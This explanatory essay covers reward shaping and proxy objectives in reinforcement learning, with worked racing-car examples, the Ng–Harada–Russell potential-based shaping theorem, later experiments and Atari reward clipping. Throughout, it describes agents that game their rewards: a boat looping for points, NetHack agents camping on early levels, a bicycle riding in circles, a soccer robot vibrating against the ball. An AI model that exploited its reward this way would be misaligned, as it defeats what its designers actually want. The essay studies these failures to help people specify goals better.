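# Reward shaping and proxy objectives in game-playing agents, and what they suggest for specifying goals

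## How a reward stands in for a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a video game or a simulated robot's workshop, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions lead to more reward over time. People don't have to show the agent the right moves, but they do have to write the rule that sets the reward. That rule usually stands in for something they want but did not, or could not, write down in full.

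Researchers have studied this substitution mostly in games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders, and many come from games. Games are practical to study because they take few resources to simulate, often run faster than real time, and come with scoring systems that their makers spent years refining to teach human players. But those scores may guide a learning algorithm badly.

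### States, actions and returns

At every step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of each car in a racing game. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the reward function produces a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy. A policy can also involve chance. In a given state it might steer left nine times in ten and brake otherwise. In most current systems a neural network computes those probabilities, and training changes the network.

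What training maximises is the return, the sum of an agent's rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward that arrives after $t$ steps, the discounted return is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps less than 0.003%. Discounting favours sooner over later, and it also keeps the sum finite when play never ends. (Many textbooks start the discounting one step later, which rescales every return equally and changes no comparison between policies.)

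In a simple training method, the agent plays a batch of games with its current policy. The algorithm compares each game's return with the batch average, makes the actions from above-average games a little more probable and those from below-average games a little less probable, and repeats the process with the new policy. Only the return distinguishes good play from bad in this loop, and nothing in it refers to the purpose of the game.

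The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines it by its states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, distribution over starting states, reward function and discount factor. The paper also considers the process without a reward function, which is a useful way to think about a game, since the mechanics stay fixed while designers try different reward functions. Each reward function ranks all possible policies by their expected return. The designers also have at least a rough ranking of their own, based on what they want. Where the two rankings disagree, training optimizes for the reward function's, and the paper bases its formal definition of a hackable reward on such disagreements.

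### Why designers add rewards

The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that training optimises in its place. In some games, designers can reward the true objective directly, but this often produces a sparse reward, one that arrives rarely and perhaps only at the end. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a sparse reward as zero for almost all states and actions. It treats sparsity as a separate problem from a wrong reward, because even a correct reward function can be hard to optimise.

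Suppose a car must make ten correct moves in a row to reach a finish line, and at each step only one of its four controls keeps it on the road. An untrained policy picks at random, so it finishes once in $4^{10}$ attempts, or about once in a million. If the road takes twenty moves, it finishes about once in a trillion. Until the first success, every game's return is zero, and so is the batch average. The training method above therefore has no differences to work with, and the policy doesn't change.

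Real games can be far longer than twenty moves. In the video game Pokémon Red, according to Dharna and colleagues, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins a badge from a gym leader. The algorithm then has to find out which of those actions helped to earn that reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. According to *Continual Learning* (2020), dense rewards make a good policy easier to learn but may take a lot of work to design, while sparse rewards are easy to write but may be very hard to learn from. Its example is a robot that earns one point for putting a basketball in the basket. This rule takes one line to write, but it can't affect what the robot learns until the robot happens to make a successful throw, out of all the ways it could launch the ball.

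So designers add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate steps. In the car example, they might give a small reward for every correct move. A random policy would then earn something on its first move one time in four, so learning could begin straight away. But the designer is now guessing how to win as well as stating what winning is. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) makes this point about car racing, where a small penalty at each step can push a car to finish quickly, but only a designer who knows the environment can choose such terms well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), which applies the same ideas to large language models, warns that each added component also gives the policy something new to exploit.

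NetHack, a dungeon game released in 1987, shows both why researchers use proxy rewards and how those rewards can fail. The game's ultimate goal is "Ascension", which requires the player to reach the bottom of a maze of monsters and traps, take a sacred amulet and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect Ascension, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it happens so rarely that a reward for it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a public NetHack competition in 2021, many of the high-scoring agents had learned to stay on the early levels and keep killing monsters, making little progress towards the amulet.

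A second reason to use a proxy is that nobody can state the true objective precisely. Dharna and colleagues give the example of keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation. A NetHack designer can always check afterwards whether the agent ascended, even if the score was misleading, but there is no such check for politeness. Designers then have to write an approximation by hand or learn one from people's judgements, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that those judgements may themselves be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

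### A racer with two ways to score

A toy example lets us calculate when a proxy goes wrong. The designers of a racing game want a car to finish the race. To encourage driving, they add a target that keeps reappearing on one patch of track. The car can drive to the finish line in 10 steps, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the race, or it can circle that patch and collect a reward of 1 every 3 steps forever.

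Finishing has a return of $10\gamma^{10}$. Circling has a return of $\gamma^3 + \gamma^6 + \gamma^9 + \dots$, which sums to $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^3)$.

| Policy | Return at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Return at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Finish after 10 steps | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Circle forever | 32.7 | 2.7 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy by a wide margin is to circle, but at 0.9 it is to finish, even though the reward function is identical in both columns. The discount factor here determines whether the car ever crosses the line, though engineers often treat it as a technical setting to tune for faster or steadier learning. Lowering it does not always help, because finishing is the best policy only when $\gamma$ is between roughly 0.80 and 0.95. Above that range, the endless small rewards add up to more than the prize, while below it, the prize ten steps away is discounted so much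 that the nearby target is worth more.

The layout of the track matters just as much. If the loop takes 12 steps instead of 3, circling at $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth about 7.8, and finishing becomes the better policy. If the finish line is 15 steps away instead of 10, the value of finishing at $\gamma = 0.9$ drops to about 2.1, and circling becomes the better policy. A designer who tested the reward on one track and then moved a few objects could get the opposite behaviour without changing the reward function.

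Patches to the reward, such as a small penalty per step to make the car hurry, should be checked with the same arithmetic. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a target worth 1, a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the target's value, still leaves circling ahead of finishing by 22.8 to 8.1. A penalty of 0.3 puts finishing ahead by 6.2 to 3.0, but it creates a new problem. If a crash ends the race with no extra penalty, a car that has found neither the target nor the finish line gets its best return by crashing at once, because that stops the penalties.

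A boat-racing agent in the game CoastRunners did settle into a loop of this kind. Dharna and colleagues conclude from this that designers have to examine the whole environment as well as the reward function.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, in an article on monetary policy. He wrote that observed statistical regularities tend "to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control, as quoted in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). The more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities.

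*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law and emphasises the amount of optimisation. Optimising a metric can improve a system up to some point, after which further optimisation does nothing or does damage. The racer fits this description. Among clumsy policies, those that hit more targets mostly drive better, so a higher score usually goes with the driving the designers wanted. This stops being true only when training gets good enough to find the loop and stay in it. A proxy can therefore look fine in early tests and fail later because the agent improved.

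Single-player games differ from Goodhart's economic setting in where the pressure on the measure comes from. When a lender uses an algorithm to score credit applicants, the applicants may change their behaviour to suit the algorithm. A single-player game has nobody to react, so the pressure comes entirely from the training process, which tries enormous numbers of behaviours and keeps those that score well.

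This result, in which an agent gets high reward in a way the designers did not intend, is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking as occurring whenever the proxy reward is much larger than the true reward for at least one state and action. That seems too broad. The racer's target gives a reward of 1 for something worth nothing to the designers, so the proxy is wrong there at every discount factor, yet at a discount factor of 0.9 the best policy never goes near the target. An error in the reward does harm only if the policy visits the states and actions where it occurs. The same paper also uses a measure that accounts for this, the average size of the error over the states and actions a policy visits.

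### Three ways to go wrong

An agent can behave in ways its designers did not want because the reward measures the wrong thing, because the environment allows an unintended way to earn the reward, or because the agent learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward.

NetHack's camping agents are a case of the wrong measure. The score rewards killing monsters, which the agents did without breaking a rule or exploiting a bug. With an unintended route, the reward itself may be sensible. Suppose the racer earns its reward only for crossing the finish line, but a flaw in the game gives a car credit for a full lap if it reverses over the line at the start. Dharna and colleagues count glitches, omissions and unintended interactions as unintended routes. They also distinguish the two problems by their repair, since designers generally correct a wrong measure by changing what they reward and close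 an unintended route by fixing the environment.

In practice these two faults overlap. One engineer might attribute the car's endless circling to the reward, which gives points for hitting targets when the aim is to finish, and remove those points. Another might attribute it to the track, where the target keeps coming back, and make the target appear only once. Either change stops the endless circling. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "fuzzy" because the reward and the environment specify the task together, so a fault in the task may not belong to either one alone.

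In goal misgeneralisation, the remaining fault, the training reward is correct but the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Suppose every training track happens to run from west to east. A policy of driving east then earns the same return in every training game as a policy of driving to the finish line, so training cannot favour one over the other. On a track that runs west, the car may skilfully drive east. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes a 2022 description by Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger, in which such an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". "Out-of-distribution" means in situations unlike those of training.

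One way to tell goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking is to run the reward function on the bad behaviour. The circling car gets a high return. The car driving east on a westbound track gets nothing, so the reward function would have scored the failure correctly if training had included such a track. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as doing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true one. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to define. The agent has to be aiming at something, and it has to do badly by the true reward. A car that merely spins off an unfamiliar road does not meet the first condition and has failed in a more ordinary way. The paper discusses a 2022 definition that formalises the first condition but does not specify how low the true reward must be. The eastbound car needs training on tracks that run in other directions. Rewriting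 its reward function would not help, because the function was already correct.

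## 1959–2003: shaping rewards and the theorem on when they are harmless

### Two early players

Game programmers had to choose between the true objective and a proxy long before reinforcement learning had its current terms. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that improved at checkers with practice. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains that the program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and picked its move assuming the opponent would try to keep that score low.

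The score was a weighted sum of board features. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and adjusted their weights as it played to bring earlier scores closer to later ones. After each move, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score its look-ahead now produced. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in the position's favour gained weight.

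But scores can agree with each other and still be unrelated to good play. Samuel admits in a footnote that the program could have ended up scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Piece advantage, a feature the program could not alter, ruled this out. It compared the two sides' pieces, valuing two kings as highly as three ordinary men. Samuel fixed its sign by hand and called it "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers and get better at it with practice.

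A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, so piece advantage was a proxy objective for Samuel's program. It worked fairly well. Over a first series of 28 games, the program went from playing very poorly to being described as "a better-than-average player", though it still had not learned to win one common ending with two kings against one. Another version memorised positions, and when every line of play eventually led to a win, nothing in its scoring favoured the shortest one. Samuel addressed this by reducing a score slightly for each move of delay, as a discount factor does in reinforcement learning.

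TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, was instead trained on the true objective. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that predicted which side would win and whether the win would be ordinary or a "gammon", which counts double. After each move, training adjusted the previous prediction towards the new one, much as in Samuel's program. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next prediction, so the corrections were ultimately based on who had won.

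The network began with random weights and played both sides. It played its first games very badly, and they often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, where human games take 50 to 60. But every backgammon game ended with a winner, so each one provided some information. By contrast, the car that needs ten correct moves in a row gets a return of zero in nearly all its early games.

After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, which Tesauro had trained on expert games. He then added hand-made features to the network's input, such as the strength of a blockade. Version 2.1, which also had more training and some look-ahead, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The added features drew on human expertise, but the reward was still the result of the game, as it later was in the strongest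 Go programs.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Random play does not always reach a result, and designers who faced that problem borrowed a technique from animal training that psychologists call shaping. Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers in the lecture slides *Shaping*. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then only for going near the slippers, then only for picking them up. The trainer withdraws each reward once the dog has learned that step, but a designer usually leaves a bonus in the reward function, so the agent can keep collecting it.

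Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. According to their account of the first experiments, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote. On each lap, the agent earned a reward while approaching the goal and received no penalty while moving away from it.

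(The story has changed in the retelling. In Parr's version the bonus is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. The passage from the original paper supports the version with the bonus for heading towards the goal.)

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To get the agent to the goal sooner, a designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step right now gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so stepping right and then left gives a total of 1. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, and enough repetitions add up to more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

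The soccer robot failed in the same way. Its designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for getting the ball. Parr says that the robot "vibrates", touching the ball over and over without ever trying to score. It did this because each touch earned a reward and losing contact with the ball brought no penalty. Parr gives no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the bicycle case.

### The theorem and its proof

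In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and traced well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack the form this requires.

Let $M$ be a Markov decision process with reward function $R$, and let $M'$ be the same process with the reward $R + F$. The shaping reward $F(s,a,s')$ is what the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. It is potential-based if there is some function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state so that

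$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every transition. The theorem states that if $F$ is potential-based, then every optimal policy in $M'$ is also optimal in $M$, and every optimal policy in $M$ is optimal in $M'$. As Klassen sets it out, the number of states is finite. If there is no discounting, every policy must also eventually reach a final state in which no more rewards arrive.

The proof takes only a few lines. Follow the agent along any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards over the first $T$ steps, counting the first step's reward in full:

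$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it, the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third subtracts it, and so on. This telescoping sum leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. If play goes on forever and $\gamma$ is below 1, the second of these shrinks to zero, so the return with shaping is the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$.

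No policy can affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because the agent is in $s_0$ before it acts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from $s_0$ by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The same argument works from any starting state. It also covers near-optimal policies, since a policy whose return is 2 below the best before shaping is still 2 below the best afterwards.

Klassen instead presents a proof using Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. Potential-based shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the same action still has the highest Q-value.

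In this example, an agent goes from state A to state B and back, with $\Phi(A)=0$, $\Phi(B)=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The table compares potential-based shaping with a plain bonus of 1 for entering B.

| Step | Weight in the return | Potential-based reward | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 |
| B to A | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Discounted total for the lap | | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 1 |

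The agent receives the plain bonus on every lap, so if it never stops, it collects a total of $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3. With the potential-based reward, laps add nothing, however many the agent completes. If it starts in B instead, its total shaping reward is −1 whatever it does afterwards, which is the $-\Phi(s_0)$ in the proof.

Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave out the factor $\gamma$ in the formula. Without it, the two steps give rewards of 1 and −1. The second reward comes a step later and is discounted to −0.9, so each lap gains 0.1 and endless laps are worth about 0.5. The error is much smaller than with the plain bonus. Whether it matters depends on the size of the potential and of the real task's rewards.

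### Why other bonuses can fail

Parr explains the formula by starting from the undiscounted case. To keep an agent from accumulating shaping reward by repeating a loop, the designer can require that the shaping rewards around every closed loop sum to zero. Shaping rewards then behave like changes in height on a hill, where every round trip climbs as far as it descends. The designer can then find the potential by choosing a base state and defining the potential of any other state as the total shaping reward collected on the way there. Every route to a state gives the same total, because each route must sum to zero when combined with the same return path.

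Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential-based form is necessary "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. For every shaping reward that lacks this form, there is some game in which adding it changes the best policy.

Such a game is easy to build with the plain bonus for entering B. In A, the agent gets a second option that ends play with a reward of 3. The best policy without the bonus is to take the 3 at once, but adding the bonus makes it better to move back and forth between A and B forever, for a return of 5.3.

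A bonus of this kind may do no harm in a particular game, as with the racing car's reappearing target at a discount factor of 0.9. A designer who knows the track can check whether the bonus is harmless, and the potential-based form is meant for designers who don't know the track or expect it to change.

After this paper, designers of large systems still set bonuses for intermediate events by hand, as OpenAI did for OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2. Parr therefore overstates the paper's influence in saying that after it "everybody changed how they do shaping".

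### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one, so a designer still has to find one that speeds up learning. An ideal choice is $\Phi = V^*$, where $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return obtainable from state $s$. In a game without chance, every optimal action then has a total reward of exactly zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent can tell a good move from a bad one immediately. A designer who knew $V^*$ would already have solved the game, so in practice the potential is a guess at $V^*$.

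Ng and colleagues give methods for building such guesses from distances and from subgoals. One of their test cases, described by Klassen, is a square grid where each step earns a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that value, a deliberately worse guess.

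In a harder version, the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to reach the goal directly. This is in effect a bonus for subgoals, but the state records which flags the agent has already picked up, so it can't drop a flag and collect the bonus again.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning's updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after each step. Suppose one learner starts from the table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives potential-based shaping rewards, while another starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives none. If both have the same experiences, their tables change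 by the same amounts throughout.

The reason is visible in the correction that the shaped learner makes, which is proportional to

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward. The unshaped learner's correction has no separate $\Phi$ terms, but its table already contains them. The estimate for the next state contributes $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the estimate for the present state contributes $-\Phi(s)$. The two corrections are equal at the first step, so they are equal at the next, and so on.

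The tables still differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' values, so the two learners also behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that with a table of discrete states, the designer may as well add the potential to the starting values and skip the shaping.

A potential is an initial estimate of which states are good, and experience gradually overwrites it. This helps explain why a bad potential does no lasting harm in theory but can still slow learning greatly. Wiewiora notes that when the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take exponentially long in the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent favors actions it hasn't tried. *The Influence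 of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) attributes the benefit of shaping to the way it concentrates exploration on a critical subset of states.

### Endings and other players

The telescoping sum has a remainder, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which vanishes if play never ends. Most games end, and then the remainder depends on where and when the agent finishes. Suppose a designer uses a racing car's speed as the potential. The car starts at rest, and finishing on the tenth step earns a reward of 10. With $\gamma=0.9$, a car that crashes at speed 20 on its fifth step has a remainder of $20 \times 0.9^5$, about 11.8. A car that crosses the line at the same speed on the tenth step has a remainder of about 7.0, and the discounted reward for finishing adds 3.9, for a total of about 10.8, so crashing becomes the better policy.

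Marek Grześ's 2017 remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up. In the example, both remainders disappear, and finishing earns 3.9 while the alternative earns 0.

Researchers still disagree about what the last state's potential should be when a time limit ends the game. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, hold that it must still be zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, leave it unchanged because the last state isn't really terminal. They calculate that with their limit of 324 steps, at most 4% of the potential is left over. The right choice probably depends on whether the limit is part of the task or only interrupts training.

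When several agents learn at once, there may be no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu et al., 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The equilibria stay the same because, as in the single-agent argument, shaping shifts all of one player's options by the same amount if the other players' policies are held fixed.

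A game can have many equilibria, however, and shaping may affect which one the players reach. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If one of these is slower for everybody, a potential that favours it early in training may lead the cars to settle on it, and it will still be an equilibrium of the original game.

The opponents' habits also change as they learn, so a potential that was sensible at first may not remain so. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time. Müller and Kudenko point out that Wiewiora's equivalence fails in that case, because a changing potential is no longer equivalent to a set of starting values.

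Other extensions have needed correction. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that a 2015 method for turning any reward into a potential-based one was found in 2022 to be able to change the best policy. The method used a potential that depended on actions and time as well as states.

### Preserving the best policy and still misleading the learner

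The theorem concerns the policy that is best once learning is over. Recent experiments show how much can go wrong before that.

Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential, $\Phi = V^*$, on a 25-by-25 grid. When the Q-values all started at 1, or all at −1, the agent failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, each action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the first mediocre action it tries looks like an improvement, so the agent keeps repeating it. Starting at zero worked much better, and a value within a hundredth of zero worked best.

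Small steps forward can also earn a negative shaping reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 gives $0.99 \times 50.4 - 50$, or about −0.1. The telescoping sum is still correct over the whole game, but a learner early in training responds to the individual steps.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar directly tested the mistake in the bicycle example and its correction. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the game. They compared four conditions: no shaping, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, a potential based on the shortest route around the lava, and a bonus that rewarded getting closer in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away. The table gives averages over ten runs for an agent that saw a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. The learning score runs from 0 to 1 and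 measures success over all of training.

| Training reward | Learning score | Early games ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-route potential | 0.84 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for getting closer | 0.00 | 7.7% |

None of the runs with the simple bonus learned the task, and neither did ten more runs on a grid with a wall in place of the lava. The trained agents moved in loops in nearly every game. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned a total reward of about 2, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal.

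The straight-line potential contains the same information about distance and satisfies the theorem, yet it more than doubled the early deaths. The potential was negative everywhere except in terminal states, where it had to be zero, and lava is a terminal state. So halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole game, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies in the lava or reaches the goal, so dying was never the best policy, but it looked attractive to an agent that had not yet learned to account for later steps.

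The shortest-route potential helped a lot here, because the agent mainly struggled to find the gap. It helped less on the wall grid, where agents without shaping already learned well. When the agent saw only a 5-by-5 patch there, three of the ten runs with this potential ended in endless loops, while no run without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the loops came from the small reward a negative potential gives at every step, even to an agent that stands still. They shifted the potential to turn those rewards into penalties, but two of ten runs still failed, so the cause is unknown. The experiments used small grids, one learning algorithm and ten runs per condition, so I would not read much into three failures. The evidence for the early deaths is stronger, since the formula predicts them and they appeared with both sizes of view.

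Forbes and colleagues found a further difficulty in a longer game, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They tested three existing ways of adding this reward without changing the best policy, and none did better than simply adding it and accepting the risk that the best policy would change. In one of the methods, the agent keeps its bonuses until the last step and then loses them all, adjusted for discounting. The size of this final penalty may explain why the method does badly in a long game. With $\gamma=0.99$, a bonus of 1 collected 1,000 steps before the end requires a final penalty of about 23,000.

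Their own method alters the bonus only where it would make the agent favour an action that the game's reward alone would not, or the reverse. Agents learned better with this method than with the plain bonus. They also prove that some rewards that preserve the best policy can't take a potential-based form. This is compatible with the 1999 result because the method relies on estimates of how much each action is worth in the game, the sort of further assumption that Ng and colleagues allowed for. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are.

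Bahrpeyma (2026) observes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while in current systems both the learner and the source of guidance change during training. For example, many systems store old experiences for reuse, and a stored reward may reflect a potential that the system has since revised.

### When the original reward is wrong

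Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the designer's original reward. If that reward is a poor proxy, the agent may learn the wrong behaviour sooner. A good potential for NetHack's score would help an agent find the policy with the highest score, even if that policy is to stay on the early levels killing monsters.

In the racing car example, with a discount factor of 0.99, circling the target was worth 32.7 and finishing was worth 9.0. If the designer adds a potential equal to minus the number of steps to the finish line, the potential is −10 at the start and zero at the line. This raises the returns of both policies by about 10, so the gap between them stays at nearly 24, even though the potential seems to strongly favour finishing.

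Müller and Kudenko make the same point about goals in general: if the original reward gives no incentive to end in a goal state, potential-based shaping "cannot create this incentive". A penalty of 0.3 per step did make finishing the best policy for the car. This was possible because the penalty is not potential-based in a game that ends. A constant penalty would correspond to a constant potential if play went on forever, but here the potential has to be zero at the finish line. The penalty therefore changes the ranking of policies. A designer with the wrong reward needs such a change, but has to work out separately whether the new ranking is right.

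## 2013–2018: the Atari score as the objective

Most video games keep a score, so researchers can use it as an agent's reward instead of designing one. After 2012 this became a standard way to test reinforcement learning, mainly on games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The score guided learning well in some games and very badly in others.

### A reward that came with the game

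*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play Atari games in an emulator. At every step the program receives the screen as a 160-by-210-pixel image and sends back one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the score since the previous frame. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test whether one algorithm could learn many different tasks. They argued that the tasks should be varied, interesting and made by an independent party, because researchers who design their own tests may unintentionally favour their own methods. The Atari had over 500 games, none of them made to test algorithms. The team tuned its algorithms on five games and then tested them on 50 others. The games already had scores that could serve as the reward, and writing a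 special reward for each game would have relied on the researchers' judgement again.

Even in these first experiments, some games' scores discouraged play. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best results came from a policy that did nothing. Winning a point at Tennis takes fairly elaborate play, but an agent can avoid losing any by never serving. The match then never ends, so the software has an option to stop a game after a set number of frames. The reward correctly ranks a good player above an idle one, but a beginner is penalized long before it learns to score.

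### DQN and reward clipping

The London company DeepMind used this test for DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The network receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimates a Q-value for each joystick action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. It stores its recent experiences and learns by repeatedly drawing 32 of them at random and making the usual Q-learning correction for each. The random draws help because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order can become unstable.

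Mnih and colleagues used the same network and settings for seven games. They compared its performance with that of a human expert who had played each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
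| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

These are real game scores, but DQN trained on a simplified version of them. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. Later papers describe this reward clipping as limiting each reward to the range from −1 to 1, which is equivalent when points are whole numbers. The agent therefore learned to maximise roughly the number of times it scored minus the number of times it lost points.

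The purpose of clipping was to let the same training setting work across games with different scoring scales. Each correction to the network grows with the size of the error, and the errors grow with the rewards. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Without clipping, a setting that produces suitable corrections for Pong would produce far too large ones for Ms. Pac-Man, and large corrections can wreck what a network has already learned.

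Clipping reduces every large reward to 1, so the agent can't tell a large prize from a small one, as Mnih and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man player can eat either one ghost for 1,600 points or two pellets for 25 each. The ghost is worth 32 times as much in the game, but the clipped rewards are 1 for the ghost and 2 for the pellets, so the agent should go for the pellets. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes a Bowling agent that learned to avoid strikes and spares because knocking pins down one at a time produced more separate rewards. Clipping also limits penalties, so a designer can't use one large penalty to outweigh everything an agent might gain from a forbidden move.

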